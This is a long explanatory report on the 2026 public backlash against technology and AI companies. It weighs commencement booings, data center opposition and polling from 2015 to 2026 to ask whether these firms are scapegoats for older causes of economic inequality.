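# The public backlash against technology and AI companies, and whether they are scapegoats for economic inequality

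## What the backlash is and what it would mean to call it scapegoating

The backlash against technology and AI companies is widespread hostility toward the companies, their products and their leaders. It shows in opinion polls, public speech, protest and votes, especially in the United States. It grew out of an older distrust of social media and search companies, and has centered on artificial intelligence since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Many people who share it expect AI to take jobs and make the rich richer. Some people in and around the industry say technology companies are becoming a scapegoat for inequality that has older and larger causes, while critics reply that the companies deserve the blame.

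The best-known scenes of this hostility came from university graduations in May 2026. On May 8 Gloria Caulfield, a real estate executive, told arts, humanities and communication graduates at the University of Central Florida that AI was the "next industrial revolution". The crowd booed, Caulfield turned around to ask what had happened, and someone yelled "AI sucks", according to 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the 'Next Industrial Revolution'*. When she added that AI had played no part in their lives a few years earlier, the graduates cheered. Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) lists similar incidents. Graduates booed the record executive Scott Borchetta in Tennessee on May 9 and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, at the University of Arizona on May 15. Graduates of a community college near Phoenix booed its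 president when she explained that a new AI system had been reading out the wrong names.

The students gave economic and environmental reasons. In News 6's *What made UCF graduates boo a commencement speaker talking AI?* (2026), one Florida graduate asked, "Why say that in a room full of creatives?" and said that AI was taking away job opportunities. *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026) reported that unemployment among college graduates aged 22 to 27 had reached its highest level in a dozen years. A recent American University graduate told the US public broadcaster NPR, in a report republished by Michigan Public, that AI was enriching billionaires and depleting the environment.

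The Florida scene is fair evidence that a crowd would express dislike of AI together, apparently without prompting, but weaker evidence about the wider public, since arts graduates have particular reasons to dislike software that writes and draws. The Arizona scene is harder to interpret. About two days before the ceremony, the Arizona Daily Star (2026) reported that student groups were asking people to boo Schmidt or turn their backs on him because of sexual assault allegations in a former partner's lawsuit. His attorney calls the allegations false and defamatory. One graduate also told Hollingsworth and Gecker that students around her were shouting about the Epstein files, in which Schmidt's name appears, though that does not imply wrongdoing. The booing grew when Schmidt turned to AI, but nobody can say how much of it was about AI.

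People who boo AI may also use it. About half of Americans aged 14 to 29 use AI daily or weekly, and Fortune (2026) called students' attitudes to it seemingly paradoxical. The crowds were also not hostile to every technology founder. On May 1, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak drew applause in Michigan by telling graduates that they had "actual intelligence", as Nautilus' *Finally a Commencement Speech That Gets AI Right* (2026) reported.

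### From goodwill to hostility

In 2015, 71 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that technology companies had a positive effect on the country, and the industry was among the better-liked parts of American business. The economist Paul Krugman points out in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* that this goodwill had gone by 2022.

Most of the fall belongs to the techlash, the turn of press, public and politicians against the large technology companies from about 2017. Four complaints drove it:

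- **Election interference.** In 2017 Facebook disclosed that Russian operatives had bought political advertisements on its platform around the 2016 election.
- **Privacy.** In 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent.
- **Social media harms.** In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers.
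- **Market power.** In 2020 the US government brought antitrust suits against both Google and Facebook.

Wages and jobs were marginal to all of this, so a search for someone to blame for inequality seems unlikely to be the main explanation for the techlash.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when many of the class of 2026 were starting college. AI companies spent the next several years telling investors and the public that AI would transform or eliminate large numbers of jobs. In January 2025 the heads of Meta, Amazon and Google sat prominently at Donald Trump's second inauguration, along with Elon Musk, who then led the administration's cost-cutting effort for several months. It is hard to say how much this alone changed public opinion, but it made the industry's leaders visible as political actors and as allies of one party.

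In the spring of 2026, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported that people across generations and parties were worried about jobs, electricity rates, the environment and the further enrichment of the wealthy. Executives at several leading AI companies told Axios that the negative opinions surprised them. Hostility to AI and its makers was a distinct factor in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, and the industry spent heavily through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

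Krugman offers five explanations for the hostility: the companies' own warnings of mass job loss, the feeling that employers and software makers are forcing AI on people, the visible burdens of data centers, an earlier loss of trust in technology products, and AI's association with a handful of very rich men. Only the warnings about jobs and the association with wealth directly concern inequality. A person can resent a data center's water use, or a search engine that no longer offers an easy way to switch AI off, without having a view on who gains from economic growth. The charge of scapegoating can therefore apply to only part of the backlash.

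### Four targets

The journalist Jasmine Sun, quoted in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026), defines AI populism as a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted", which out-of-touch billionaires make and push onto an unwilling public. This seems to describe accurately how many people talk, but it merges four possible objects of blame: the technology, the companies that sell it, the founders who run them, and the very rich as a class.

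The incidents of 2026 had different targets. Caulfield sells neither chatbots nor chips, so the Florida graduates were booing the technology. In April someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center project, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Three days later a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to The New Republic, the suspect had written a manifesto about AI as a threat to human existence, which suggests that the attack had little to do with wages.

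The distinction matters because the evidence differs for each target. AI could displace workers whoever owned it. Companies decide what to build, whom to sell it to and which laws to lobby against, while founders are responsible for their own statements and political donations. The very rich include heirs, financiers and retailers who have never run a technology company, and much of their wealth comes from property, share prices and tax rules that long predate ChatGPT. If economists found that AI had so far destroyed few jobs, the case against the technology would weaken, but the case against the very rich would change little.

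### The K-shaped economy, labor share and displacement

In 2020, commentators described the uneven recovery from the pandemic as K-shaped. In a K-shaped economy, the income, wealth or spending of people at the top rises while everyone else's stagnates or falls, like the two arms of the letter.

Suppose a town's only income comes from one firm, with an owner and ten clerks. After paying all its costs except wages, the firm has $1 million a year. Each clerk earns $60,000, so the clerks receive $600,000 and the owner keeps $400,000. The labor share, the part of total income that goes to workers, is 60 percent. The owner then installs software that does the work of two clerks, dismisses them, and sells a little more. Leaving aside the price of the software, the firm now has $1.1 million to divide. The eight remaining clerks receive $480,000 at the old wage, and the owner keeps $620,000. The town's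 income has risen 10 percent, but its labor share has fallen to about 44 percent. The owner earns 55 percent more, the remaining clerks earn the same as before, and the two dismissed clerks earn nothing.

Those two were displaced, meaning that they lost their jobs because a machine now does the work. The graduate whom the firm would have hired next spring, but now won't, has also been displaced, although layoff counts don't include her. Many of the booing students feared this kind of loss.

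The three conditions can also occur separately. If the owner keeps all ten clerks and her shares double in a rising stock market, the town's wealth splits into a K with no displacement. Its labor share does not change either, because national income statistics leave out gains in asset prices. If the two dismissed clerks find equally good work within a week, their displacement has almost no lasting effect on inequality. So the claim that AI is producing a K-shaped economy could mean either that AI is replacing workers or that a boom in AI shares is enriching shareholders, and each of these needs its own evidence.

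### What would count as scapegoating

The word "scapegoat" comes from the biblical goat that the Israelites sent into the desert carrying their sins. Modern scholars disagree about how broadly to define scapegoating. *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating* (2012), by the psychologists Rothschild, Landau and colleagues, defines it as attributing "inordinate blame for a negative outcome" to a person or group. *Scapegoating of ethnic minorities* (2021), by the economists Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, uses a narrower definition, in which aggrieved members of a majority take revenge on innocent people, usually a vulnerable minority. *Guilt, blame, and oppression* (2022), by the philosopher Celia Edell, narrows it further to shifting blame onto marginalized groups and away from oppressive systems and the people who benefit from them.

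Under Edell's definition, a technology billionaire could hardly be a scapegoat and might well be one of the people scapegoating protects. That would settle the dispute without any evidence, whereas the broader definition leaves it open. There is also a psychological reason to think that powerful targets qualify. Rothschild and colleagues draw on the psychologist Peter Glick's argument that a scapegoat has to be "viable", meaning that people must believe it both able and willing to have caused the harm. Technology founders who command vast resources and predict that their own products will cause mass unemployment fit that description well, but so would people who really had caused the harm.

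In the dispute over AI, scapegoating means blaming a target for much more of a harm than it caused, so that larger causes escape blame. Whether this is happening depends on three tests: whether the blame is disproportionate, whether larger causes escape it, and whether someone gains by redirecting it.

Proportion is the easiest of these to measure. Suppose that in the year the software arrives, four more clerks lose their jobs because orders fall. If the town blames the software for all six losses, it is right about only a third of them. In real cases, causes interact, so their shares may not add up to a whole. Much of the anger at AI is also about jobs that people expect to lose, and economic data can't yet confirm or refute those expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the causal sense of "blame", in which a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbor, from the moral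 sense, which applies to agents who have done something wrong. A company that caused few layoffs but misled the public about them might deserve more moral blame than its causal share would suggest.

An experiment by Rothschild and colleagues shows how blame that is partly earned can still become excessive. They asked 114 people on a midwestern American campus to rate, from 1 to 6, how much oil companies were to blame and deserved punishment for environmental destruction. Beforehand, one group read that everyday habits such as driving caused the destruction, and rated how well those habits described them. Another read that its causes were unknown, and a third answered questions about personality. The third group's average rating was 3.94, a substantial amount of blame, and few people would say oil companies deserve none. The average was 4.53 among people reminded of their own part and 4.66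 among people told that the causes were unknown, although neither group had learned anything new about oil companies. The researchers attribute the first increase to guilt and the second to a loss of the sense of control. The experiment cannot establish that 3.94 was the correct amount of blame, and the comparison group had not been thinking about environmental harm at all, a weakness the researchers tried to remove in a second study. But the results do suggest that blame can rise for reasons unconnected with the target's conduct.

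Excessive blame alone does not make AI companies scapegoats, because people can blame one cause more without blaming others less. Someone may be too hard on AI companies and equally hard on tax policy, trade and landlords, in which case none of these has escaped blame. Testing whether other causes escape blame requires evidence on how people divide responsibility among several candidates, and whether attention to one reduces attention to the others.

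As for gain, Brzezinski argues in *Scapegoating narratives in political economy* that scapegoating stories spread most easily where the truth is complicated, the data are in doubt and people benefit from avoiding blame. All of these conditions hold for AI and inequality. A politician might prefer attacking a chatbot company to defending a vote on taxes. An employer might blame AI for job cuts it would have made anyway, which is known as AI-washing. Comfortable voters could gain too. In *Displacing blame over the ingroup's harming of a disadvantaged group*, Rothschild, Landau and colleagues studied reactions to the hardship of working-class Americans. They argue that outrage at a third party, in this case illegal immigrants, can relieve people's guilt over their own group's part in that hardship. Taken alone, gain is the weakest of the tests, because somebody also benefits from most true accusations.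 AI companies also stand to gain if the public comes to see them as scapegoats.

### The Luddite precedent

Both sides of the argument cite the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Historians now mostly reject the popular picture of Luddites as people who hated technology. Many were skilled machine operators, and they chose which machines to smash: wide knitting frames that made cheap, inferior goods in the Midlands, steam looms in the North West, and cloth-finishing machines in Yorkshire. The National Archives' *Record revealed* describes a protest against employers who used new machines to replace skilled workers and drive down wages, and notes that Luddites also wrote petitions and organized public protests. Some asked for higher minimum wages and an end to child labor. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine breaking "collective bargaining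 by riot", a substitute for strikes, which were impractical because workshops were scattered.

The Luddites had economic troubles besides machines. Britain's wartime trade restrictions had closed foreign markets and provoked American retaliation. EBSCO's account describes goods piling up in warehouses, layoffs, wage cuts and two poor harvests that sharply raised food prices. The historian Kevin Binfield, on a page published by Murray State University, concludes that machines were not the major threat to these workers but "simply the most accessible targets" for anger and direct action.

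The Luddites' attacks on the frames may have been scapegoating in one respect, because they were out of proportion to the frames' share in causing the distress. But the anger was also directed at larger causes. One letter signed "E. Lud" threatened to shoot farmers on their way home from market unless they sold grain at a reasonable price. And the employers who owned the machines really were using them to cut wages. The writer Brian Merchant, quoted in National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, holds that the protest was about how owners used technology to erode pay and working conditions.

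The Luddites' choice of target was thus a poor guide to what they believed about causes. People attack what they can reach, and a graduate with debts, high rent and no job offer might boo a speaker who praises AI because the speaker is there. The boo does not show how the graduate would divide the blame.

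## The argument that technology companies will be blamed for inequality

The claim that technology companies are scapegoats is largely a forecast of how people like that graduate will divide the blame. Few of those who make it set out every step. Pieced together from their statements, the argument runs as follows:

1. The gains from AI go to a small number of people whom the public can name.
2. The losses, suffered or feared, fall on millions of people.
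3. The winners announced in advance that their product would take jobs.
4. Other causes of hardship, such as housing costs, interest rates, tariffs, tax policy and trade, have no comparable face.
5. Anger will therefore settle on technology companies, whatever their true share in the harm.

The first three premises are reasons to expect people to blame the companies, even if the companies deserved all of the blame. The fourth explains why people might not blame larger causes, and the phrase "whatever their true share" makes the forecast a claim of scapegoating.

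Suppose a household is $6,000 a year worse off: $3,000 from rent, $1,500 from tariffs, $1,000 from loan interest, and $500 from freelance work lost to AI. If it directs half its anger at AI companies, which caused a twelfth of the loss, it blames them out of proportion. Now suppose AI's part grows to $3,000. If the anger stays the same, it never depended on what the companies did, and the strong version of the prediction is right. If the anger grows too, the household was exaggerating a real cause. This probably describes most people better, but it is a milder charge, so the two versions need separate tests.

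Supporters of the first premise can cite Fortune (2026), which reports that Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin became $101 billion and $92 billion richer in 2025. Most people also have few ways to share in such gains. *The Industry that Taught Me Not to Fear Should Start Being Afraid*, an essay by a venture capitalist, reports that under 15 percent of American companies with over $100 million in revenue are publicly traded. For the second premise, Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace up to 9 percent of the American labor force, about 15 million people, over a decade, though he expects the disruption to be temporary. The third premise is hardly in dispute, since several AI executives have forecast heavy job losses.

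The fourth premise is the weakest. Presidents impose tariffs, and voters routinely blame presidents for a bad economy. Health insurance is dull and complicated, yet *AI populism's warning shots* (Sun, 2026) notes that many disillusioned young people saw the murdered chief executive of UnitedHealthcare as a justified target. The premise is defensible only in a narrower form, which is that no other cause has famous people who both profit from the harm and predicted it. Central bankers earn nothing extra by raising interest rates, and most landlords aren't famous, but a president who imposes tariffs is still hard to reconcile with even this narrower premise.

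### Who expects the anger

In a column for The Blaze, James Poulos, editor at large of the conservative company Blaze Media, makes the fullest case that AI and its makers are scapegoats. His argument rests on timing. He writes that Americans were troubled but not furious when smartphones and social media spread around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. Covid lockdowns, inflation, exhausted savings and rising living costs followed, and by his account these had put a middle-class life out of reach for millions of people before capable AI appeared. He argues that AI has become "the perfect scapegoat" because people feel they can fight it and its makers in a way they cannot fight their own downward mobility.

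Poulos accepts that the industry deserves some blame and that its leaders fed the fear by predicting the end of paychecks. But he worries that destroying AI would leave the failures of finance and government untouched. He also complains that anyone who points to a cause other than AI risks being accused of making excuses. If this is common, larger causes are escaping blame, but Poulos does not measure how often it happens. The timing argument is sound for losses that people had suffered by 2022, but it is weaker against a graduate's fear of next year's job market.

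*The Final Straw* (Salzman, 2026) gives a similar account. Salzman, who sells AI to large companies, describes a class war that had been building for decades, with household debt at a record $18.8 trillion. But he expects people to reject AI because its benefits are not reaching them, and rejecting it for that reason would not be a mistake about what caused inequality.

Most of the wealthy people who warn of unrest likewise do not call the anger misplaced. On June 25, 2026, the billionaire investor Mark Cuban wrote on X that "the fight against data centers has nothing to do with data centers". *Everyone agrees that you hate AI, but only Mark Cuban sees why* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he called them "a proxy for the hate towards AI" and for the concentration of wealth that AI is creating. In his view, the anger is justly directed at AI companies, and data centers stand in for them. Cuban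 told the companies to stop buying politicians and hiring celebrities, to ask towns and working artists what they need, and then to pay for it. He argued on commercial grounds that the companies will not get the data centers and power they need without public consent.

Some evidence supports the proxy claim. Morrone (2026), in *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, reported a poll in which only a small fraction of data center opponents lived near one. The pollster, Milltown Partners, advises leading AI labs. Distance also proves little, because people far from a data center may still expect it to raise their electricity bills. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Zillionaires Are Starting to Get Scared*, doubts that the public cares as little about power prices, water and pollution as Cuban implies. *Data centers became the symbol of the wealth gap* (2026), from the investor Jason Calacanis's show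 This Week in Startups, was sympathetic to Cuban's post but included proposals for soundproof windows, free electricity and an end to the use of generators. Those proposals would make little sense if the opposition had nothing to do with data centers.

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist worth $11.5 billion and an investor in OpenAI, expects fear of AI to be the biggest issue of the 2028 presidential election. *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish* (Munis, 2026) quotes him as telling a conference in March 2026 that "the single biggest danger to AI adoption is politics." Khosla stands to gain from adoption, but he concedes the critics' main economic point, that AI will favor capital over labor. He proposes taxing capital gains like ordinary income and using the money to end income tax for people who earn less than $100,000. He deserves some credit for sincerity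 because he would pay more under this proposal, although a hostile government would cost him much more.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has stated much the same bargain explicitly. In a January 2026 essay, he urged billionaires to support a well-designed tax on AI wealth or face "a bad version designed by a mob", Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reported. He also said people who expect to become trillionaires cannot assume nobody will complain, according to Briefly's *Anthropic CEO warns tech titans not to dismiss the public's AI concerns*. OpenAI warned in an April policy blueprint that AI could concentrate wealth and power, and its foundation later committed $250 million to help workers and communities through the disruption. Both companies would gain from a settlement that let them keep building.

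Larry Fink, the head of the asset manager BlackRock, came closest to naming the K-shaped economy when he said at Davos in January that the gains from AI had gone to the richest few. Fortune took the remark as an allusion to the K-shaped economy. BlackRock's funds hold shares in many of the companies that produced those gains.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software and defense company Palantir, has given the most alarming warnings. In an interview with TBPN, a technology talk show that OpenAI now owns, he wondered what would happen to everyone who did not prosper from AI, and asked, "Are they gonna lynch us?" He predicted a movement that would first go after billionaires' money and then nationalize AI. By June he expected full nationalization within two years, according to The Next Web's *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*. Karp also comes closer than Cuban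 or Khosla to describing the anger as punishment for its own sake. Rude Vulture's *The Wealth Tax Isn't Going To Help The Poor* quotes him as saying that everyone knows a wealth tax would only hurt the rich, and that this is "enough to get it done". Karp offered no evidence for this claim about voters' motives.

Karp has a business interest in this argument, since Palantir sells to the military and he directs part of his warning at AI companies that resist military work. He also scolds executives who boast of replacing staff with AI when the real reason may be a stronger competitor (Fore, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says executives who brag about their AI cuts*). Yet in 2025 he said that Palantir aimed to increase its revenue tenfold while cutting its staff from 4,100 to 3,600. His co-founder Joe Lonsdale similarly complained that companies that hired too many people in 2021–2023 now pretend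 their layoffs are "due to AI productivity". If Lonsdale is right about this AI-washing, some employers are themselves using AI as a scapegoat for layoffs.

A backlash costs investors money whether or not the companies deserve it, so financial analysts can set aside the question of fairness. Morgan Stanley strategists who met American investors named job loss and electric bills as the main concerns and warned of more resistance to data centers, according to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors*. Jefferies, another investment bank, told clients that opposition and canceled projects were "sapping confidence". SpaceX warned in its prospectus that disruption from AI could bring restrictions or unrest. Companies list remote dangers in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what SpaceX executives expect. Investors, meanwhile, kept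 putting money into AI.

### Distrust that the companies earned

Krugman starts with the companies' behavior. Of his five explanations, the one about their own forecasts most directly contradicts the scapegoat argument. Krugman holds that AI executives predicted a jobs apocalypse for money, both to impress Wall Street and to frighten businesses into buying AI before their competitors did. If he is right, the third premise describes a sales strategy, and the public is simply believing what the executives said. He adds that financial markets reward companies for adopting AI quickly, apparently regardless of results, and that companies under this pressure order their workers to use it.

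The marketing explanation may be too simple. *A Seat on the Rocket Ship* recounts Sun's reporting for the New York Times, in which people in the industry were much grimmer about jobs in private than on the record. They "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic", Sun wrote. People inflating the danger to raise money would presumably sound grimmer on the record. Perhaps some executives exaggerated and others believed what they said, but in either case the companies chose to build the product.

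Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, argues in a Goldman Sachs interview quoted by Lichtenberg that the industry could choose to build more tools that complement workers, and that larger job losses will follow within 10 to 15 years if it does not. The venture capitalist's essay supports his argument. "Every second pitch these days", its author writes, is about how an AI agent can automate the most jobs in the shortest time. The author acknowledges having profited from the system, so this statement goes against the author's own interest.

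Schneier and Sanders, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, worry that AI companies are getting too little scrutiny. They regard local objections to data centers as legitimate, but fear that these obscure the power and political influence of the data centers' owners. Poulos, by contrast, thinks that anger at AI companies protects a failed system of government. Neither claim about where attention goes is supported by measurement.

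Even if the companies earned the distrust, they may be getting too much of the blame for inequality. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, written in October, Krugman (2026) dates much of the economic problem to before AI. He writes that workers' share of income was already falling, and that AI is speeding the decline by drawing investment from housing and factories to data centers that employ few people. He expects slower wage growth rather than mass unemployment. If so, people who blame AI for holding down their pay may be partly right but wrong about how it happens.

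### Anger at elites, with AI as its latest object

On another reading, the backlash against AI continues a conflict that began long before AI. Sun thinks the anti-elite and nihilistic attitudes of recent American politics are turning into anger at AI billionaires. The journalist David Wallace-Wells, quoted in *The populist backlash against A.I. is accelerating* (2026), says the biggest AI labs look to many people "like the new faces of American oligarchy".

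Brian Merchant, the historian of the Luddites, thinks the term "AI populism" makes the phenomenon sound newer than it is. His essay *AI as the new avatar of American capitalism* (2026) responded to the booing in Florida. In a passage that *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* quotes, Merchant argues that people see AI as an extension of "an already inequitable system" and as speeding up its inequality. He believes the students understood this.

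*The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* argues that since about 1980 elites in English-speaking countries have taken most of the gains from globalization and automation, and pushed the risks onto workers through weaker unions, insecure contracts and expensive housing. It argues that people who remember this do not believe promises to share the gains from AI. The Chinese are more optimistic about AI despite high youth unemployment, which the paper attributes to decades of rising living standards. This comparison is suggestive, but China differs from the United States in too many other ways for it to be strong evidence.

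Like Poulos's, this reading is that people are directing old grievances at a new target, but the two differ on whether the target is innocent. Here, AI founders belong to the elite in question, so anger at them is not misdirected, though they may be taking the blame for decades of decisions that other people made. The Spectator argues that nothing radicalizes people like the belief that a machine took their job and "a billionaire has pocketed the difference". The belief would have that effect whether or not it was true.

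Politicians' use of AI also complicates the charge that technology companies are scapegoats. Sun calls AI "a perfect political bogeyman" because people can cite its unknown effects to justify whatever policy they already wanted. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, uses it as a new reason for public health insurance or a tax on billionaires. This is opportunistic, but it draws attention to taxes and health care, which are among the larger causes of inequality that scapegoating is supposed to hide.

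### Experience and insecurity

In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily offers a simpler explanation: disruption produces winners and losers, and many Americans, judging by the past 20 years of technology, are not convinced that they will be among the winners. This overlaps with Krugman's account of lost trust but puts less weight on what AI executives have said. If Persily is right, people would have been about as suspicious of more careful executives, and better messaging will not win them over now. But the past 20 years of technology also brought people services they use every day, so Persily would also need to explain why they remember the losses more than the benefits.

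In an essay that Lichtenberg describes, Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and fellow at MIT, notes that people in nearly all of the 30 countries in one survey viewed AI more favorably than Americans did. He attributes this to the American labor market. A worker who loses a job receives about 67 percent of previous wages in Norway, 66 percent in France and 60 percent in Germany, while an American may lose both income and the family's health insurance. If he is right, Americans' fear is reasonable, but AI companies are getting blame that belongs partly to Congress. However, 30 countries are a small sample, and they differ in wealth, politics and experience of technology as well as in unemployment benefits.

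Krugman, Merchant and Sun all write newsletters, and their readers may enjoy seeing the industry criticized. But all three have much less money at stake in the argument than Khosla, Karp or Amodei.

### What evidence would separate the readings

Each reading implies something that the others do not, or at least do not require.

| Reading | Evidence that would favor it | Evidence that would count against it |
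|---|---|---|
| Scapegoating (Poulos) | Hardship of any kind raises blame of AI companies, even where AI played no part, and people who blame them more blame other causes less | Blame follows AI's actual effects, or people blame several causes at once |
| Earned distrust (Krugman) | Hostility rises after specific conduct or forecasts, among comfortable people as well as struggling ones | Companies with very different records attract equal hostility |
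| Anger at elites (Merchant, Sun) | People who distrust banks, insurers and politicians are also the most hostile to AI | Hostility is just as strong among people who trust other institutions |
| Past experience (Persily) | People who lost from earlier technologies are more hostile than people who gained, and new messages change little | Opinion swings quickly with what executives say |
| Insecurity (Kedrosky) | Hostility is lower where unemployment benefits and health coverage are better, among otherwise similar people | Well-protected workers fear AI just as much |

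Some of the most familiar evidence doesn't help much. A poll showing that most people blame AI companies for inequality would fit every row unless it also covered taxes, trade, employers and government. The collapse of goodwill before ChatGPT is more informative. It fits Krugman's and Persily's accounts and the anti-elite reading, but it is hard to reconcile with Poulos's view that Americans never turned on social media with anything like their present fury. Sun observes that many people put OpenAI and Anthropic together under "Big Tech". This is hard to reconcile with Krugman's account, because if companies earn distrust by their conduct, people should distinguish between them.

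## Polls on trust in technology companies and AI, 2015 to 2026

Polls can test some of these interpretations, but only where one organization has asked the same question in the same words year after year. Being "more concerned than excited" about AI, expecting it to do "more harm than good" and having "very little" confidence in technology companies are different opinions. A difference between a 2023 figure for one and a 2026 figure for another may reflect the wording of the questions rather than a change in public opinion.

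### The companies

Pew asks Americans whether technology companies have a positive or negative effect on the way things are going in the country. *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact*, from the Benton Institute, reports that positive answers fell from 71 percent in 2015 to 50 percent in 2019, while negative answers rose from 17 to 33 percent. Positive views fell by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans. This fall came before the pandemic and three years before ChatGPT's release, so neither ChatGPT nor the uneven recovery from the pandemic can explain it.

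Republicans soured on big business in general after 2019. The share who thought large corporations had a positive effect fell from 54 percent in 2019 to 26 percent in October 2022, according to Pew surveys that the Institute for Public Relations summarized. Their opinion of banks fell almost as much, while Democrats' opinions of both changed little. The reputation of technology companies may well have suffered as part of this broader decline.

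The share of Americans who thought social media companies had too much power and influence in politics rose from 72 percent in 2020 to 78 percent in February 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Views of Technology Companies* (2024). Most of the increase came from Democrats, who went from 63 to 74 percent, while Republicans were already at 82 percent in 2020.

Since 2020, Gallup's annual survey of confidence in institutions has included "large technology companies". Gallup asks people whether they have a great deal, quite a lot, some or very little confidence in them. In 2020, 32 percent chose one of the top two answers. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,001 adults, put the figure at 20 percent, the lowest so far. The margin of error is four points, so the 12-point drop since 2020 is almost certainly not due to chance, though the drop from 24 percent in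 2025 could be.

Confidence in nearly every institution fell between 2020 and 2026. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) reports that average confidence has been below 30 percent for five years in a row. Confidence in the fifteen other institutions included in both the 2020 and 2026 surveys fell by about nine points on average, only slightly less than the drop for technology companies. But 2020 is an unusual starting point, because early in the pandemic confidence had jumped from 36 to 51 percent for the medical system and from 29 to 41 percent for public schools. Both later fell back.

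Starting the comparison in 2024 gives a different result. Technology companies lost seven points by 2026, while the other institutions lost about one on average. Banks and big business each gained a point. General anger at elites does not easily explain this, because it should have hurt banks at least as much. The difference suggests that something about technology companies in particular changed over those two years, though big business, at 17 percent, still ranks below them.

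The technology industry does much better in Gallup's ratings of business sectors. In August 2025, 59 percent of Americans had a positive view of the "computer industry", according to Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*. Only farming rated higher among the 25 sectors, and the average was 38 percent. The computer industry's rating had recovered from 51 percent in Gallup's 2021 survey, a record low at the time. In that survey, 35 percent viewed the "internet industry" positively and 40 percent viewed it negatively.

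The wording probably explains much of the contrast. "Computer industry" may make people think of laptops, while "large technology companies" may make them think of Meta and Google. If so, people object more to the companies' size and power than to the making of useful machines, and a pollster could make the industry look popular or unpopular by choosing which term to use.

### General views of AI

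Since 2021 Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The latest figures, from a survey of 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026, are in Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The table shows them alongside Gallup's confidence series and the share of adults who have used ChatGPT, which comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). All figures in the table are percentages.

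| Year | Gallup: confidence in large technology companies | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited about AI | Same question, ages 18–29 | Gottfried and colleagues: use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 29 | 37 | 31 | – |
| 2022 | 26 | 38 | 29 | – |
| 2023 | 26 | 52 | 42 | 18 |
| 2024 | 27 | 51 | 39 | 23 |
| 2025 | 24 | 50 | 47 | 34 |
| 2026 | 20 | 52 | 55 | 44 |

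Almost all of the rise in concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became famous. Concern among adults as a whole has barely changed since. Confidence in large technology companies did not change when concern about AI jumped, and it fell after 2024, when concern was flat. If people saw the technology and the companies as a single thing, their opinions of both would presumably have worsened together. In 2023, however, many people may not have thought of AI as a product of the large companies, since its best-known maker was then a fairly new firm.

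The timing also bears on Poulos's argument that people are blaming AI for older hardships. American inflation in 2022 was the worst in about four decades, yet concern about AI was almost the same as in 2021, so hardship alone did not raise it. Poulos could reply that people could not blame AI until it was capable enough, and the table cannot rule that out.

Other polls show somewhat different trends over the same years. Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share answering "more harm" fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). In 2026, 52 percent chose equal harm and good, and 9 percent chose more good.

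In YouGov's polling, the share of respondents with negative views of AI rose from 34 percent to just over 50 percent in the three years to May 2026, Axios reported. That rise is difficult to reconcile with Pew's results, which stayed flat. Many people may have already been uneasy about AI in 2023 but undecided, and have since come to dislike it. Pew would have counted them as concerned all along, while YouGov would have counted them as negative only recently.

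Optimism about AI was already low in 2024. The Next Web reported that 17 percent of the public that year expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 56 percent of AI experts. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults about AI's effect on society, and 16 percent expected it to be positive and 40 percent negative.

In its largest survey of the year, Pew asked 5,273 adults on October 12–18, shortly before the midterm elections, about AI's likely effects over the next 20 years. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports sharp increases in the share expecting AI to harm the environment and K-12 education (schooling up to age 18). Young adults drove both increases. More people also worried that AI was moving too fast, a view that 63 percent had already held in February. *Americans have majorly soured on AI this year, Pew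 poll finds* (Bonk, 2026) reports that people were especially wary of AI's effects on news and human relationships.

Worries about schools, rivers and friendships have little to do with who gets rich. If frustration about money were the main cause of the backlash, it would be hard to see why worry about education rose so sharply. Economic worry also grew. The share of adults telling Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026, and in Gallup's 2026 survey with Bentley, 79 percent expected job losses within ten years. The October survey took place during a campaign in which candidates and super PACs were arguing about AI, so some of the change may be temporary.

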